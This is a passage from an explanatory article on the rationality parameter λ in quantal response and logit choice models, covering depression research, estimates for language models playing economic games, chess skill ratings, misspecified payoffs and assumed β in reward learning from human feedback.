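An experimenter could separate the two by adding another thing that people care about, such as waiting time. Suppose a healthy person's log-odds of choosing an option rise by 2 for each extra coin it offers and by 1 for each minute it saves. If depression halves the value of coins, these figures become 1 and 1, but if it halves λ, they become 1 and 0.5. The test would fail if depression also changed how much people mind waiting, so it would work best with several things that people like or dislike.

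Whether patients have a lower λ depends on how researchers combine the evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) covers 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. In the 19 studies that reported λ, it was on average 0.215 standard deviations lower in patients. If the values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would have a lower λ than a randomly chosen control about 56% of the time.

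The original studies used different tasks and models, so Pike and Robinson also tried to make the results comparable. They used each person's fitted parameters to simulate that person's choices in five standard tasks, then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. The difference in λ shrank to just 0.003 standard deviations. Instead, patients appeared to learn more from punishments, by about 0.11 standard deviations.

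This result is less certain than it looks. Pike and Robinson give a confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.004 for the difference in λ, but the interval is that narrow because it is based on millions of simulated choices. With 3,085 real people, the margin of error can't be much smaller than 0.07. The simulations also start from the original fitted parameters, so they can't correct mistakes in the original models. Pike and Robinson add that their method is relatively poor at recovering differences in sensitivity, and that the difference in λ was larger when they accounted for study quality.

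Other studies have mostly found weak links or none. *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* compared four groups in a psychiatric sample, and the data were 4.5 times as likely if the groups had the same choice variability as if they differed. In *Investigating Learning, Decision-Making, and Mental Health in Pregnancy* (2025), depressive symptoms were not measurably related to how closely choices followed learned values among 190 people who had never given birth. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* (2025) reports slightly noisier choices in young people with more anhedonia, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

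By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021) found that depressed people with more severe anhedonia were more sensitive to rewards, although they learned more slowly. Neither relationship appeared when the analysis also included people without depression.

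## What does a fitted value say about a language model?

Researchers now have language models play the games they once gave to people, and fit the same formulas to the models' choices. The fitted λ describes a model together with its prompt, its settings and the payoffs the analyst assumed. Changing any of these can change the estimate a lot.

### Temperature acts as a second λ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/T). T is the sampling temperature, which users of many models can set. This is the logit rule with scores instead of payoffs and 1/T instead of λ.

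Suppose a model has to answer with the letter of one of two options, and the better option's letter scores higher by κ (kappa) for each unit of the payoff gap g. Then

log-odds of the better option = κg / T

so an analyst who fits the logit rule gets λ = κ/T. If κ is 0.8 and the gap is 1, the model chooses the better option 69% of the time at T = 1, 83% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.2, although its scores never change.

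In this simple case, the analyst can multiply the fitted λ by T to recover κ. Raw estimates from different studies aren't comparable, because researchers choose different temperatures. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) used 1.0 so that the models would not always give the same answer. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, requested 0.8 for six OpenAI models. They also requested a top-p of 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens before the draw. With that setting, a model that would otherwise pick the better of two options 96% of the time picks it every time. The fitted λ is then infinite, and multiplying it by T no longer recovers κ.

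Scores can also depend on things other than payoffs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that three openly available models favoured actions labelled with certain letters in repeated games. Suppose the favoured letter adds 3 to an option's score, κ is 2 and T is 1. At a payoff gap of 1, the model picks the better option 99% of the time when that option has the favoured letter and 27% when the other option has it. If the experimenter gives the better option each letter equally often, the overall rate is 63%, and the fitted λ is 0.54 instead of 2.

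Sobotka and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to extract an estimate of the opponent's play from each language model's internal state. A best response to that estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play in about 95% of games. The conclusion held when they replaced the sampled choices with each model's most likely action, so temperature doesn't explain the lower earnings.

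### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out a line of reasoning first and then answer. The probability of option a is then a sum over every line of reasoning r that the model might write:

p(a) = sum of P(r) × p(a after r)

If the reasoning ends in a clear conclusion, the answer is almost certain, so nearly all the randomness comes from P(r). Temperature still affects P(r), but this effect does not multiply the log-odds of the answer by 1/T.

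For example, suppose option A is better by one unit and the model can open its reasoning in three ways. At T = 1, one opening has a 40% probability and leads to option B, and the other two have 30% each and lead to A. The model picks A 60% of the time, which gives a λ of 0.41. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 47%, 26% and 26%, so the model picks A only 53% of the time and λ falls to 0.12. Close to T = 0, it almost always picks B. If the model had answered directly, halving the temperature would have raised the share of A choices from 60% to 69%.

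### A finite λ without any randomness

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026), the three models that answered directly had a λ of about 1.9 to 2.0 per point. These values were finite even though the researchers always took the highest-scoring token, which amounts to a temperature of zero and makes a model give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt.

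These models played 144 games with two options for each player and payoffs from 1 to 4 points. Each game came in four versions, which varied the letters and order of the options. The apparent noise comes from differences between games and between versions, because a model may choose the lower-payoff option in one game and the higher-payoff option in another. The model would give the same answer each time if the same prompt were repeated.

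The fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, reasons before it answers. Its λ was roughly half that of the other three models and in the same range as that of people who had played these games. Yet in the games that players can solve by ruling out bad options, GPT-OSS played closer to the Nash equilibrium than the other models did.

The likely reason is that Ferraz and colleagues calculated the payoff gap against an opponent who tosses a coin. Suppose option A pays 3 if the opponent goes left and 1 if the opponent goes right, while B pays 2 if the opponent goes left and 4 if the opponent goes right. Against a coin-tossing opponent, B pays one point more on average. But if going left is always better for the opponent, a player who realizes this should choose A. With a λ of 2, the fitted formula gives A a probability of only 12%, so a model that regularly makes such choices gets a lower λ because it looks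 further ahead.

Two models with nearly the same λ can also work differently inside. Ferraz and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2.5, one with additional training to follow instructions. The two versions gave the same answer to 555 of 576 prompts. In the instruction-trained version, the strength of an internal signal for the payoff gap helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the gap itself. They found no such link in the other version.

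### An audit of a bluffing game

The most thorough check of λ estimates for language models is *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, in which Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct their own work. They examined 1,855 games among seven models, all at a temperature of 1.

In their bluffing game, each player gets a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. At the same time, each player sets the lowest claim they will challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who challenges a true claim loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

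They could estimate λ in this game for five of the models:

| Model | λ | 95% interval | Bluffs when holding 1, 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 | 73% |

The intervals are narrow enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not treat this as a ranking by rationality. They call the values summaries that depend on the payoffs and the model, partly because the formula used the wrong payoffs, taken from a payoff index for an earlier description of the game in which a player earns the number they claim. In the actual game, the claim only has to beat the opponent's.

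The index sets the chance of a challenge at 40% in the first round. At that chance, a player holding 5 gets 5.24 points for telling the truth and 3.2 for claiming 6, while a player holding 2 gets 2.24 for the truth and 3.2 for claiming 6. Telling the truth scores higher for every number from 3 to 6, so a model that never bluffs appears to follow payoffs most of the time. This may be why GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed least, has the highest λ. The index also updates the chance of a challenge by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model's own estimate.

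The same models also played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, without knowing how many rounds there would be. All six models with usable data got a λ of zero, with upper limits of 0.002 or less. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5% of the time, although a λ of zero normally means random choice. The index for this game is mostly higher for defection, so no positive λ can describe a player who reliably cooperates. Steady cooperation can be sensible when neither player knows which round is the last.

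Pechon-Elkins and Chun then tested whether λ helps predict new choices. They fitted several models of behaviour to 70% of the bluffing games and used them to predict whether a player holding 1, 2 or 3 would bluff in the remaining games. For all five language models, a single fixed bluffing rate predicted these choices better than the logit rule. For GPT-4o-mini, the fixed rate typically gave the actual choice a probability of 70%, while the logit rule gave it 50%, the same as a coin toss. The difference was smaller for Claude Haiku, at 54% against 50%.

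The best-fitting λ for this decision was zero for almost all the models. The positive values in the table probably come mostly from rounds with higher numbers, where the index favours the truth and the models usually told it. A fixed rate doesn't fully describe the behaviour either. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time when holding 1, 82% when holding 2 and 88% when holding 3, a pattern that neither the logit rule nor the game's equilibrium predicts.

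In one test of temperature's effect, Claude Haiku played itself at four settings from 0.3 to 1. Its bluffing rate varied between 50% and 65% without a clear trend. With only ten games at each temperature, the test was too small to show whether temperature affects λ. Reading the model's token scores would be a better test, but it requires access to them.

### When a model doesn't answer

The first version of the study, released in March 2026, contained a more basic error. The software limited each response to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Two reasoning models, Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, often reached the limit before answering. The software then inserted a default move without marking it. In the bluffing game, it recorded a claim of 1 and a challenge threshold of 5 for 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns and 86% of GPT-5-mini's.

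In the prisoner's dilemma, the default move was to defect, and it accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's turns. The first version reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in this game and described its "strategic defection timing". Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn both the estimate and the description. The estimate was high because defecting is usually the best move according to the index, so a model that often failed to answer looked more rational than models that cooperated on purpose.

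A similar problem affected an auction, where the default bid, recorded when a model didn't answer, was half of the item's value to the bidder. That is also the equilibrium bid, so Kimi K2's missing answers made it seem to bid almost perfectly. Researchers can't detect such errors from a λ estimate, because the formula fits inserted moves as readily as real ones. They have to compare the recorded moves with the model's raw responses.

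### The same game in other words

If λ measured a model's response to payoffs, describing the same payoffs in different words should not change it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried three descriptions of the bluffing game on two models, with ten games for each combination. These are the bluffing rates for players holding 1, 2 or 3:

| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
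| Original, with a story about claims and challenges | 8% | 59% |
| Formal, in academic language | 67% | 59% |
| Minimal, with only the payoffs | 65% | 58% |

GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often with the new descriptions, while Claude Haiku hardly changed. Only the original description used the word "bluff", and the two new ones showed the range of allowed claims in every round, so we can't tell which change had the effect. But the experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini's λ of 1.11 applies to one particular wording.

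(The first version had reported that both models stopped bluffing completely under the new descriptions. That was another software error, which turned missing data into zeros.)

### Ranking models and comparing them with people

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ranks 22 models in 13 games with truncated QRE, in which λ rises by γ with each level of reasoning. It compares models by their average level of reasoning and treats γ as a feature of the game. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games, although smaller models sometimes matched or beat them. Instructions to reason step by step helped some weaker models but could lead stronger ones to make worse choices.

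The average level and γ are hard to estimate separately. Suppose one option is better by one unit whatever the other player does, and a model chooses it 80% of the time. An average level of 0.92 with an enormous γ fits this exactly, and so does an average level of 2 with a γ of about 0.9. Ranking models by average level therefore requires using the same γ for all of them. In this game, that ranking would be the same as ranking them by how often they choose the better option.

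Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that unless researchers test for fixed tendencies and badly recorded answers, differences between models in such studies may reflect only these problems. The estimates also depend on the prompt. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimated reasoning was better with a female persona than with a male one.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave psychological tests to five models and 360 people, with 120 people for each test. In one test, the Iowa gambling task, players draw cards from four decks and learn which decks pay best in the long run. Choice consistency, the parameter that plays the role of λ for learned values, was higher in all five models than in people.

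In the Cambridge gambling task, players see how many of ten boxes are red and how many are blue, then bet on the colour of the box that hides a coin. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more consistent than people in this task. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the more likely colour almost every time, unlike people, so their lower consistency probably comes from how much they bet. An analyst who looked only at the colours would rate all five models above people.

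### Estimates for newer models

Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, in twelve games that people had played in a 2008 study by Selten and Chmura. Logit QRE fit the people's choices well but fit the models' choices badly. On average, the fitted equilibrium gave each observed outcome about 99% of its actual frequency for people, but only about 78% for pairs of models. Each pair of models played a game 200 times, which is enough to rule out sampling error as the main reason for the poor fit.

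Part of the misfit may come from using one λ for both players, since 30 of the 36 pairings are between different language models. But Zhao and colleagues also fitted their own, much more flexible model, with a separate allowance for error in each action, and it described the language models only slightly better. They don't report a λ for each language model, and with a fit this poor, such values would be hard to interpret.

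They also tested the models on games with more options. In one three-option game, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached the Nash equilibrium in 98–99% of plays against themselves or each other. Like a person's perfect record, such data can only rule out low values of λ. GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study appeared, so comparing the strongest current models will require games with smaller payoff gaps.

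## Is a higher value a sign of skill or intelligence?

Rogers and colleagues call λ "skill", and researchers who rank people by λ usually mean something similar. The word is fair when everyone faces the same decisions and the analyst has scored the options by what people are trying to achieve. Even then, λ measures skill only at that task, and a player with a higher λ can lose money as a result when opponents adapt.

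### Why precision pays against a fixed opponent

Suppose the payoffs of the options are fixed, as in a choice between gambles or a game against opponents who don't react. Someone who follows the logit rule then earns an average of

E = p(a)u(a) + p(b)u(b) + …

To see how E changes with λ, take the logarithm of the logit formula:

ln p(a) = λu(a) − ln[exp(λu(a)) + exp(λu(b)) + …]

As λ rises, the first term grows at the rate u(a) and the second at the rate E, so p(a) itself changes at the rate p(a)[u(a) − E]. Options that are better than the person's current average become more likely, and options that are worse become less likely. Multiplying each of these rates by the option's payoff and adding them up gives

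rate of change of E = [p(a)u(a)² + p(b)u(b)² + …] − E²

The right side is the variance of the payoffs under the person's own choices. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the options are worth the same, so a higher λ means a higher average payoff whenever the options differ in value.

For example, if the options are worth 10, 9 and 5, someone with a λ of 0 earns 8 on average, with a variance of 4.7. At λ = 1, they earn 9.71 on average, with a variance of 0.30. Raising λ further adds little because few mistakes remain.

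By a similar calculation, the maximum likelihood estimate of λ is the value at which the formula predicts the same average payoff as the person's actual choices. If two people face the same decisions, the one whose choices have the higher average payoff gets the higher λ, even if neither of them follows the logit rule. (Anyone who does worse than random choice gets a λ of zero.) This holds whenever the analyst treats the payoffs as fixed, but not when the analyst solves for an equilibrium.

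*The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) fits a λ to each player of a security game, with the defender's strategy held constant, and compares the values to see who is "more rational". If the players face the same rounds, ranking them by λ gives the same order as ranking them by average expected score, so λ is as valid a measure of skill as the score is.

### Rating chess players by their moves

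Chess is the best place to test whether a higher value is a sign of skill, because players' Elo ratings provide an independent measure of skill based on game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games. Chess programs can also evaluate each move.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a program called Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in more than 6,000 tournament games. They grouped the games by the players' ratings and fitted two parameters to each group. If δ is how much worse a move is than the best one, the move gets a weight of

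y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

The sensitivity s is the size of the differences that players can detect, so a smaller s means a more discerning player. The consistency c describes how reliably players avoid moves they can tell are worse. If c were 1 and the probability of each move were proportional to its weight, this would be the logit rule with λ = 1/s. Regan and Haworth got better results by instead setting the probability of a move with weight y to the best move's probability raised to the power 1/y.

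These are some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009:

| Elo rating | Sensitivity s | Consistency c | Chose the program's first choice | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 48% | 0.102 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 45% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 43% | 0.137 |

Across the twelve rating levels, s falls with every step up except one. The smooth rise in c is less impressive, because Regan and Haworth fitted a straight line to their first estimates of c and then estimated s again. But players with the same rating had nearly the same s in different decades. At a rating of 2500, for example, s was 0.091 in the late 1970s, 0.092 in the early 1990s and 0.093 in the late 2000s.

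The errors in the table are measured in pawns and adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player is. Regan and Haworth noticed that players made larger errors when one side had an advantage, so they gave errors in those positions less weight. Dropping from three pawns ahead to two and a half counts only a third as much as dropping from level to half a pawn behind. This makes sense if players care about winning rather than about their lead in pawns.

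The results support reading a λ-like parameter as skill, but they don't support the logit rule. According to the fitted formula, a player rated 2700 choosing between two moves in a level position finds the better one 68% of the time if the other is a tenth of a pawn worse, and 90% of the time if it is a whole pawn worse. A player rated 1600 does so 63% and 79% of the time. The stronger player is more accurate in both cases, but their λ falls from 7.6 per pawn at the small gap to 2.2 at the large one, whereas the logit rule requires it to stay constant. Mixing easy and difficult positions could cause such a fall, just as mixing precise and careless people does.

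Regan and Haworth also fitted averages for groups, so their results don't show how well one person's moves would predict that person's rating. They estimated that their program, at the search depth they used, played at a level of about 2650 to 2700, so when it chose a different move from a player rated 2700, the player may have been right.

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) defines a player's strength more simply, as the smallest difference in evaluation at which they can tell which of two moves is better. This threshold plays the same role as s, except that the player always identifies the better move when the difference is above the threshold and can't when it is below.

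### When the position matters more than the player

Chess players are harder to compare when they face different positions. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used a chess program to evaluate more than 37,000 positions from the matches of fourteen world champions. José Raúl Capablanca had the smallest average error, but he tended to play simpler positions. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

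Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, measured how much the position matters. They studied endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely, so every mistake can be identified with certainty. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million positions from online amateur games and 880,000 from games between top players.

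Anderson and colleagues' main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of available moves that are blunders. The error rates fit well with a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder (this c is unrelated to Regan and Haworth's). The best-fitting c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If a sound move is worth 1 and a blunder 0, this is the logit rule with λ = ln c, or about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the top players. They caution that their model doesn't quite match the usual quantal response, because it treats all blunders as equally bad.

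Here is how often each group should blunder according to the model:

| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The top players do better in every row, but they blunder more often in the most dangerous positions than amateurs do in the safest. The real games show the same pattern. Players rated 2700 made more errors when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 made when 30% were. Among the amateurs, a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of possible moves that were blunders raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating.

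Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict whether a player had blundered, using a set of moves, half of which were blunders. They were right 75% of the time using features of the position, 55% using the players' ratings, and 53% using the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the features of the position did not improve the predictions.

This is a good reason not to judge someone by a single mistake, but it doesn't refute the reading of λ as skill. Ratings do little to predict any one move, yet a player rated 1800 should score about 97% of the points against one rated 1200, because a slightly lower chance of error on each move adds up over a game. And when Anderson and colleagues compared players in the same position, ratings predicted blunders better, with 62% accuracy.

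More seriously, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones in some common positions. These players had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain from a deliberate blunder. They may have shared a habit that usually works but fails in these positions. Fitting λ to data from only one of these positions would rank the players in the wrong order.

### Scored on the wrong payoffs

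Chess players mostly want the same thing, but people choosing between gambles may not. Suppose a woman can have $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. The coin toss is worth $50 on average, but she takes the $40 every time. The λ that fits these choices depends on the payoff the analyst assumes. If the payoff is average money, she always chooses the worse option, and her λ is zero. If the payoff is the square root of money, the $40 is worth 6.3 and the coin toss averages 5, so she always chooses the better option, and her λ is infinite.

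The opposite error makes a poor decision-maker look highly rational, because a high λ shows only that someone reliably chooses the options the analyst scores highest. If a chess player always captures the most valuable piece he can, an analyst who scores moves by the value of the captured piece would give him an infinite λ, even though opponents could easily trap him by offering a piece.

People's abilities can also change which option is best for them. Suppose a narrow target is worth 60 points and a broad one 20. An expert archer hits the narrow target half the time and the broad one always, so the narrow one earns more on average (30 points against 20). A beginner hits the narrow target 10% of the time and the broad one 70%, so the broad one is better (14 points against 6). If both archers always choose their better target, both have an infinite λ, but the expert scores more than twice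 as many points on average. If the analyst used the expert's hit rates for both, the beginner's estimated λ would be zero.

*Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) estimates two kinds of skill together, with a separate parameter for each. One parameter measures how accurately the agent can hit a target, and the method uses this accuracy to calculate the value of each target. The other parameter, λ, measures how well the agent chooses between targets given those values.

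### When precision loses money

In a game, opponents may react to a player's precision. Suppose Row earns 9 if Row plays up and Column plays left, 1 if Row plays down and Column plays right, and nothing otherwise. Column earns 1 whenever Row earns nothing. Column has a λ of 2 and knows how often Row plays up.

If Row goes up with probability p, Column earns 1 − p on average by going left and p by going right. The gap between them is 1 − 2p, so Column goes left with probability

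q = 1 / [1 + exp(−2(1 − 2p))]

If Row chooses at random, p is 0.5 and Column also goes left half the time. Row then earns 4.5 on average by going up and 0.5 by going down, for an overall average of 2.5.

A perfectly precise Row would go up whenever q, the probability that Column goes left, is more than 10%, because 9q is then greater than 1 − q. If Row always goes up, Column goes left 11.9% of the time. Going up is still Row's better option, so this is an equilibrium, but Row now earns only 9 × 0.119, or about 1.07.

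| Row's λ | Row goes up | Column goes left | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 37% | 2.34 |
| 1 | 79% | 24% | 1.84 |
| 5 | 93% | 15% | 1.33 |
| infinite | 100% | 12% | 1.07 |

The variance result applies only if the opponent's behaviour stays the same, so this doesn't contradict it. If Column kept going left half the time, a perfectly precise Row would earn 4.5. Row loses money because Column expects Row to be precise and avoids going left.

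*Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) reports the same effect in a version of the battle of the sexes with all payoffs multiplied by −1. In some of its equilibria, Row gains by becoming less rational, because of how Column responds.

How much a high λ hurts a player depends on what opponents know. Strangers who meet once in a laboratory can't see each other's λ, so a high one may do a player no harm. Among people who play each other regularly, the player with the highest λ may well not earn the most. A poker player who always makes the obviously best bet reveals how strong their cards are, and most people would call someone who varies their bets more skilled.

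### Looking further ahead

Choosing precisely and thinking ahead are different abilities. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 differ only in how far ahead they think. Rogers and colleagues point out that in truncated QRE, players with a higher λ necessarily have more accurate beliefs about others. An analyst who fits this model therefore can't detect people who choose precisely but badly misjudge their opponents.

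Suppose two players each face 100 chess positions with two possible moves, one of which is better by one unit. The better move is obvious in 80 positions and takes deeper calculation to find in the other 20. Anna never looks beyond her next move but always plays what seems best, so she gets the 80 easy positions right and the 20 hard ones wrong. Ben calculates far enough in every position but makes a careless slip in one out of five, whether easy or hard. Both are right 80% of the time, so both get a λ of ln 4, or about 1.4, even though Anna needs to learn to calculate and Ben needs to check his moves.

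*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes a related problem in detecting cheats. The international chess federation's standard method, which Regan developed, relies on how often a player's moves match a program's first choice. A cheat could get help only in the hardest positions and still have the same overall match rate as an honest player. Turk and Polson's method also uses the order in which accurate moves and difficult positions occur, and it caught such cheats in simulated games.

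Studies of other board games also separate planning depth from noise. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that players plan further ahead as they become more expert. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, relates it to a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

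In the model in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, a player may choose a bad move because they misjudge a position, overlook one of its features, or stop considering a line of play too early. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* similarly describes an expert who searches about five moves deep, and it represents randomness with a separate temperature. If an analyst fitted only λ to such players, an improvement in any of these abilities could raise the estimate.

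### Consistency with any preferences at all

Researchers can avoid choosing a payoff function by testing whether any would fit a person's choices. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 problems, people divided points between two accounts, knowing that a coin toss would decide which account paid out. Points were cheaper in one account than in the other, and the prices varied from problem to problem. They then calculated an efficiency index like the one Nitsch and colleagues used, which is 1 if some utility function could explain all of a person's choices.

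The index and λ can give completely different results. Suppose someone can have 100 points in one account or 50 in the other, or any mixture on the straight line between those two options. The account that can hold 100 points is X in half the problems and Y in the other half.

| Rule | Average points | λ if payoffs are average points | Consistency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cheaper account | 50 | infinite | 1 |
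| A random mixture | 37.5 | 0 | usually well below 1 |
| Everything in account X | 37.5 | 0 | 1 |
| The same number of points in each | 33.3 | 0 | 1 |

The last rule is sensible for someone who can't bear any risk, because it guarantees 33.3 points. But it earns less on average than dividing the points at random, so its estimated λ is no higher than that of guessing. The rule gets a perfect score on the consistency index, but so does always putting everything in account X, even when account Y offers twice as much at the same odds. Choi and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. To check for this kind of mistake, they added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

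People's consistency was almost unrelated to how much risk they took, with a correlation of 0.11. A λ based on average points would reflect both consistency and risk-taking.

After allowing for income, education and other characteristics, households had 15–19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The result is only a correlation, but it changed little when they added further controls.

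Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, found less sign of a general ability. They compared 1,055 Chinese shoppers' choices in a similar experiment with two years of their supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables. People who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket. In a second experiment, with 302 people, consistency in dividing money between risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with consistency in sharing money with a stranger, and at 0.31 with consistency in choosing food. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills.

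The lack of a link with the supermarket is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index may not measure much there. A statistical test could distinguish 77% of the shoppers from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. Shoppers' choices also varied with the season and discounts, so some of the apparent contradictions may have been sensible responses to changing circumstances.

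### When "skill" is a fair word

Researchers can reasonably interpret λ as skill if they compare people on the same decisions, with the same amount of time and the same stakes. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* notes that estimates of λ can differ by an order of magnitude between games, so a higher value from a different game is little evidence of greater skill. In a game, the opponents should also play the same way against everyone, which an experimenter can arrange by having a computer play their role.

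One way to check the payoffs is to estimate λ twice, first assuming that people value only expected money and then using a utility function that allows for each person's risk aversion. If the same people rank highest both times, differences in risk aversion are unlikely to explain the ranking. If the order changes a lot, the first ranking probably reflected what people wanted more than how well they chose. The decisions should also include some that require looking ahead, or the ranking will miss that part of skill.

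Saying that λ measures intelligence is a much stronger claim than saying it measures skill, because λ in one task would then have to predict how well people do at very different ones. There is little evidence that it does. Pike and colleagues found that λ in one task was a poor predictor of λ in another, and in the Danish data, people with higher scores on a reasoning test chose only slightly more accurately. A high λ also doesn't require reasoning. A program that looks up moves in the solved endgames that Anderson and colleagues used never blunders, so its λ there is infinite, but it can't choose a move when there are seven pieces on the board.

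## What goes wrong when AI systems learn goals from people and assume a value?

Experimenters usually know the payoffs and estimate λ, but researchers who build AI systems often assume a value of λ and use people's choices to estimate the payoffs. If the assumed value is wrong, the system may infer too much from a careless choice or too little from a careful one, and it can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

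In reward learning, a system collects people's choices and looks for a reward function, a score for every outcome, that would make those choices likely. This requires a model of how choices depend on rewards, usually the Boltzmann-rational model, which is the logit rule with β in place of λ. Developers train chatbots this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores.

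### How much one choice counts

Suppose a household robot can carry a cup of coffee over its owner's laptop or around it. At first it gives equal probability to two possibilities: the owner prefers the route around the laptop by one unit of reward, or prefers the direct route by one unit. The owner then picks the route around. This choice is exp(β) times as likely under the first possibility as under the second. If the robot assumes a β of 0.2, its probability that the owner prefers the route around rises from 50% to 55%. With a β of 1 it rises to 73%, and with a β of 5 to over 99%.

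Assuming a high β is risky if the owner sometimes slips. Suppose the owner either prefers the route around by three units or doesn't care, and takes that route nine times out of ten. If the owner does prefer it, their β is about 0.73.

| Assumed β | Odds after nine choices of the route around and one of the direct route |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 to 1 that the owner cares |
| 0.73 | 40 to 1 that the owner cares |
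| 5 | 3,200 to 1 that the owner doesn't care |

An owner who doesn't care would take the route around in half of cases, so each of the nine choices can favour the first possibility by 2 to 1 at most. The evidence from the slip has no such limit. At β = 5, the model gives a slip of three units a probability of about one in three million, so the slip outweighs everything else the owner did.

The robot would avoid this error if it could also consider weaker preferences. At β = 5, a preference of 0.44 units explains the ten choices as well as a preference of 3 units does at β = 0.73, because the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the size of the preference. If a system can learn rewards of any size, doubling β for every choice halves the learned rewards without changing their order. A wrong β does more harm when the possible rewards have fixed sizes, or when the system combines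 choices of different quality.

### Too high is usually worse than too low

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested wrong values of β in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. Simulated people demonstrated a route, chose between two routes, or stopped the robot partway. The system used the person's true β, a default of 1, or a value fitted beforehand. To fit β, it collected five pieces of feedback on each of four rewards it had already been given.

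When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted value gave much better results than the default and nearly matched the true value. Assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a one. A low value makes the system slower to reach firm conclusions, which gives it time to recover from people's mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a low value is safe partly because the true reward best explains the choices of someone who never errs, whatever β the system assumes. This isn't quite right, because a reward with larger gaps between options would explain those choices even better.

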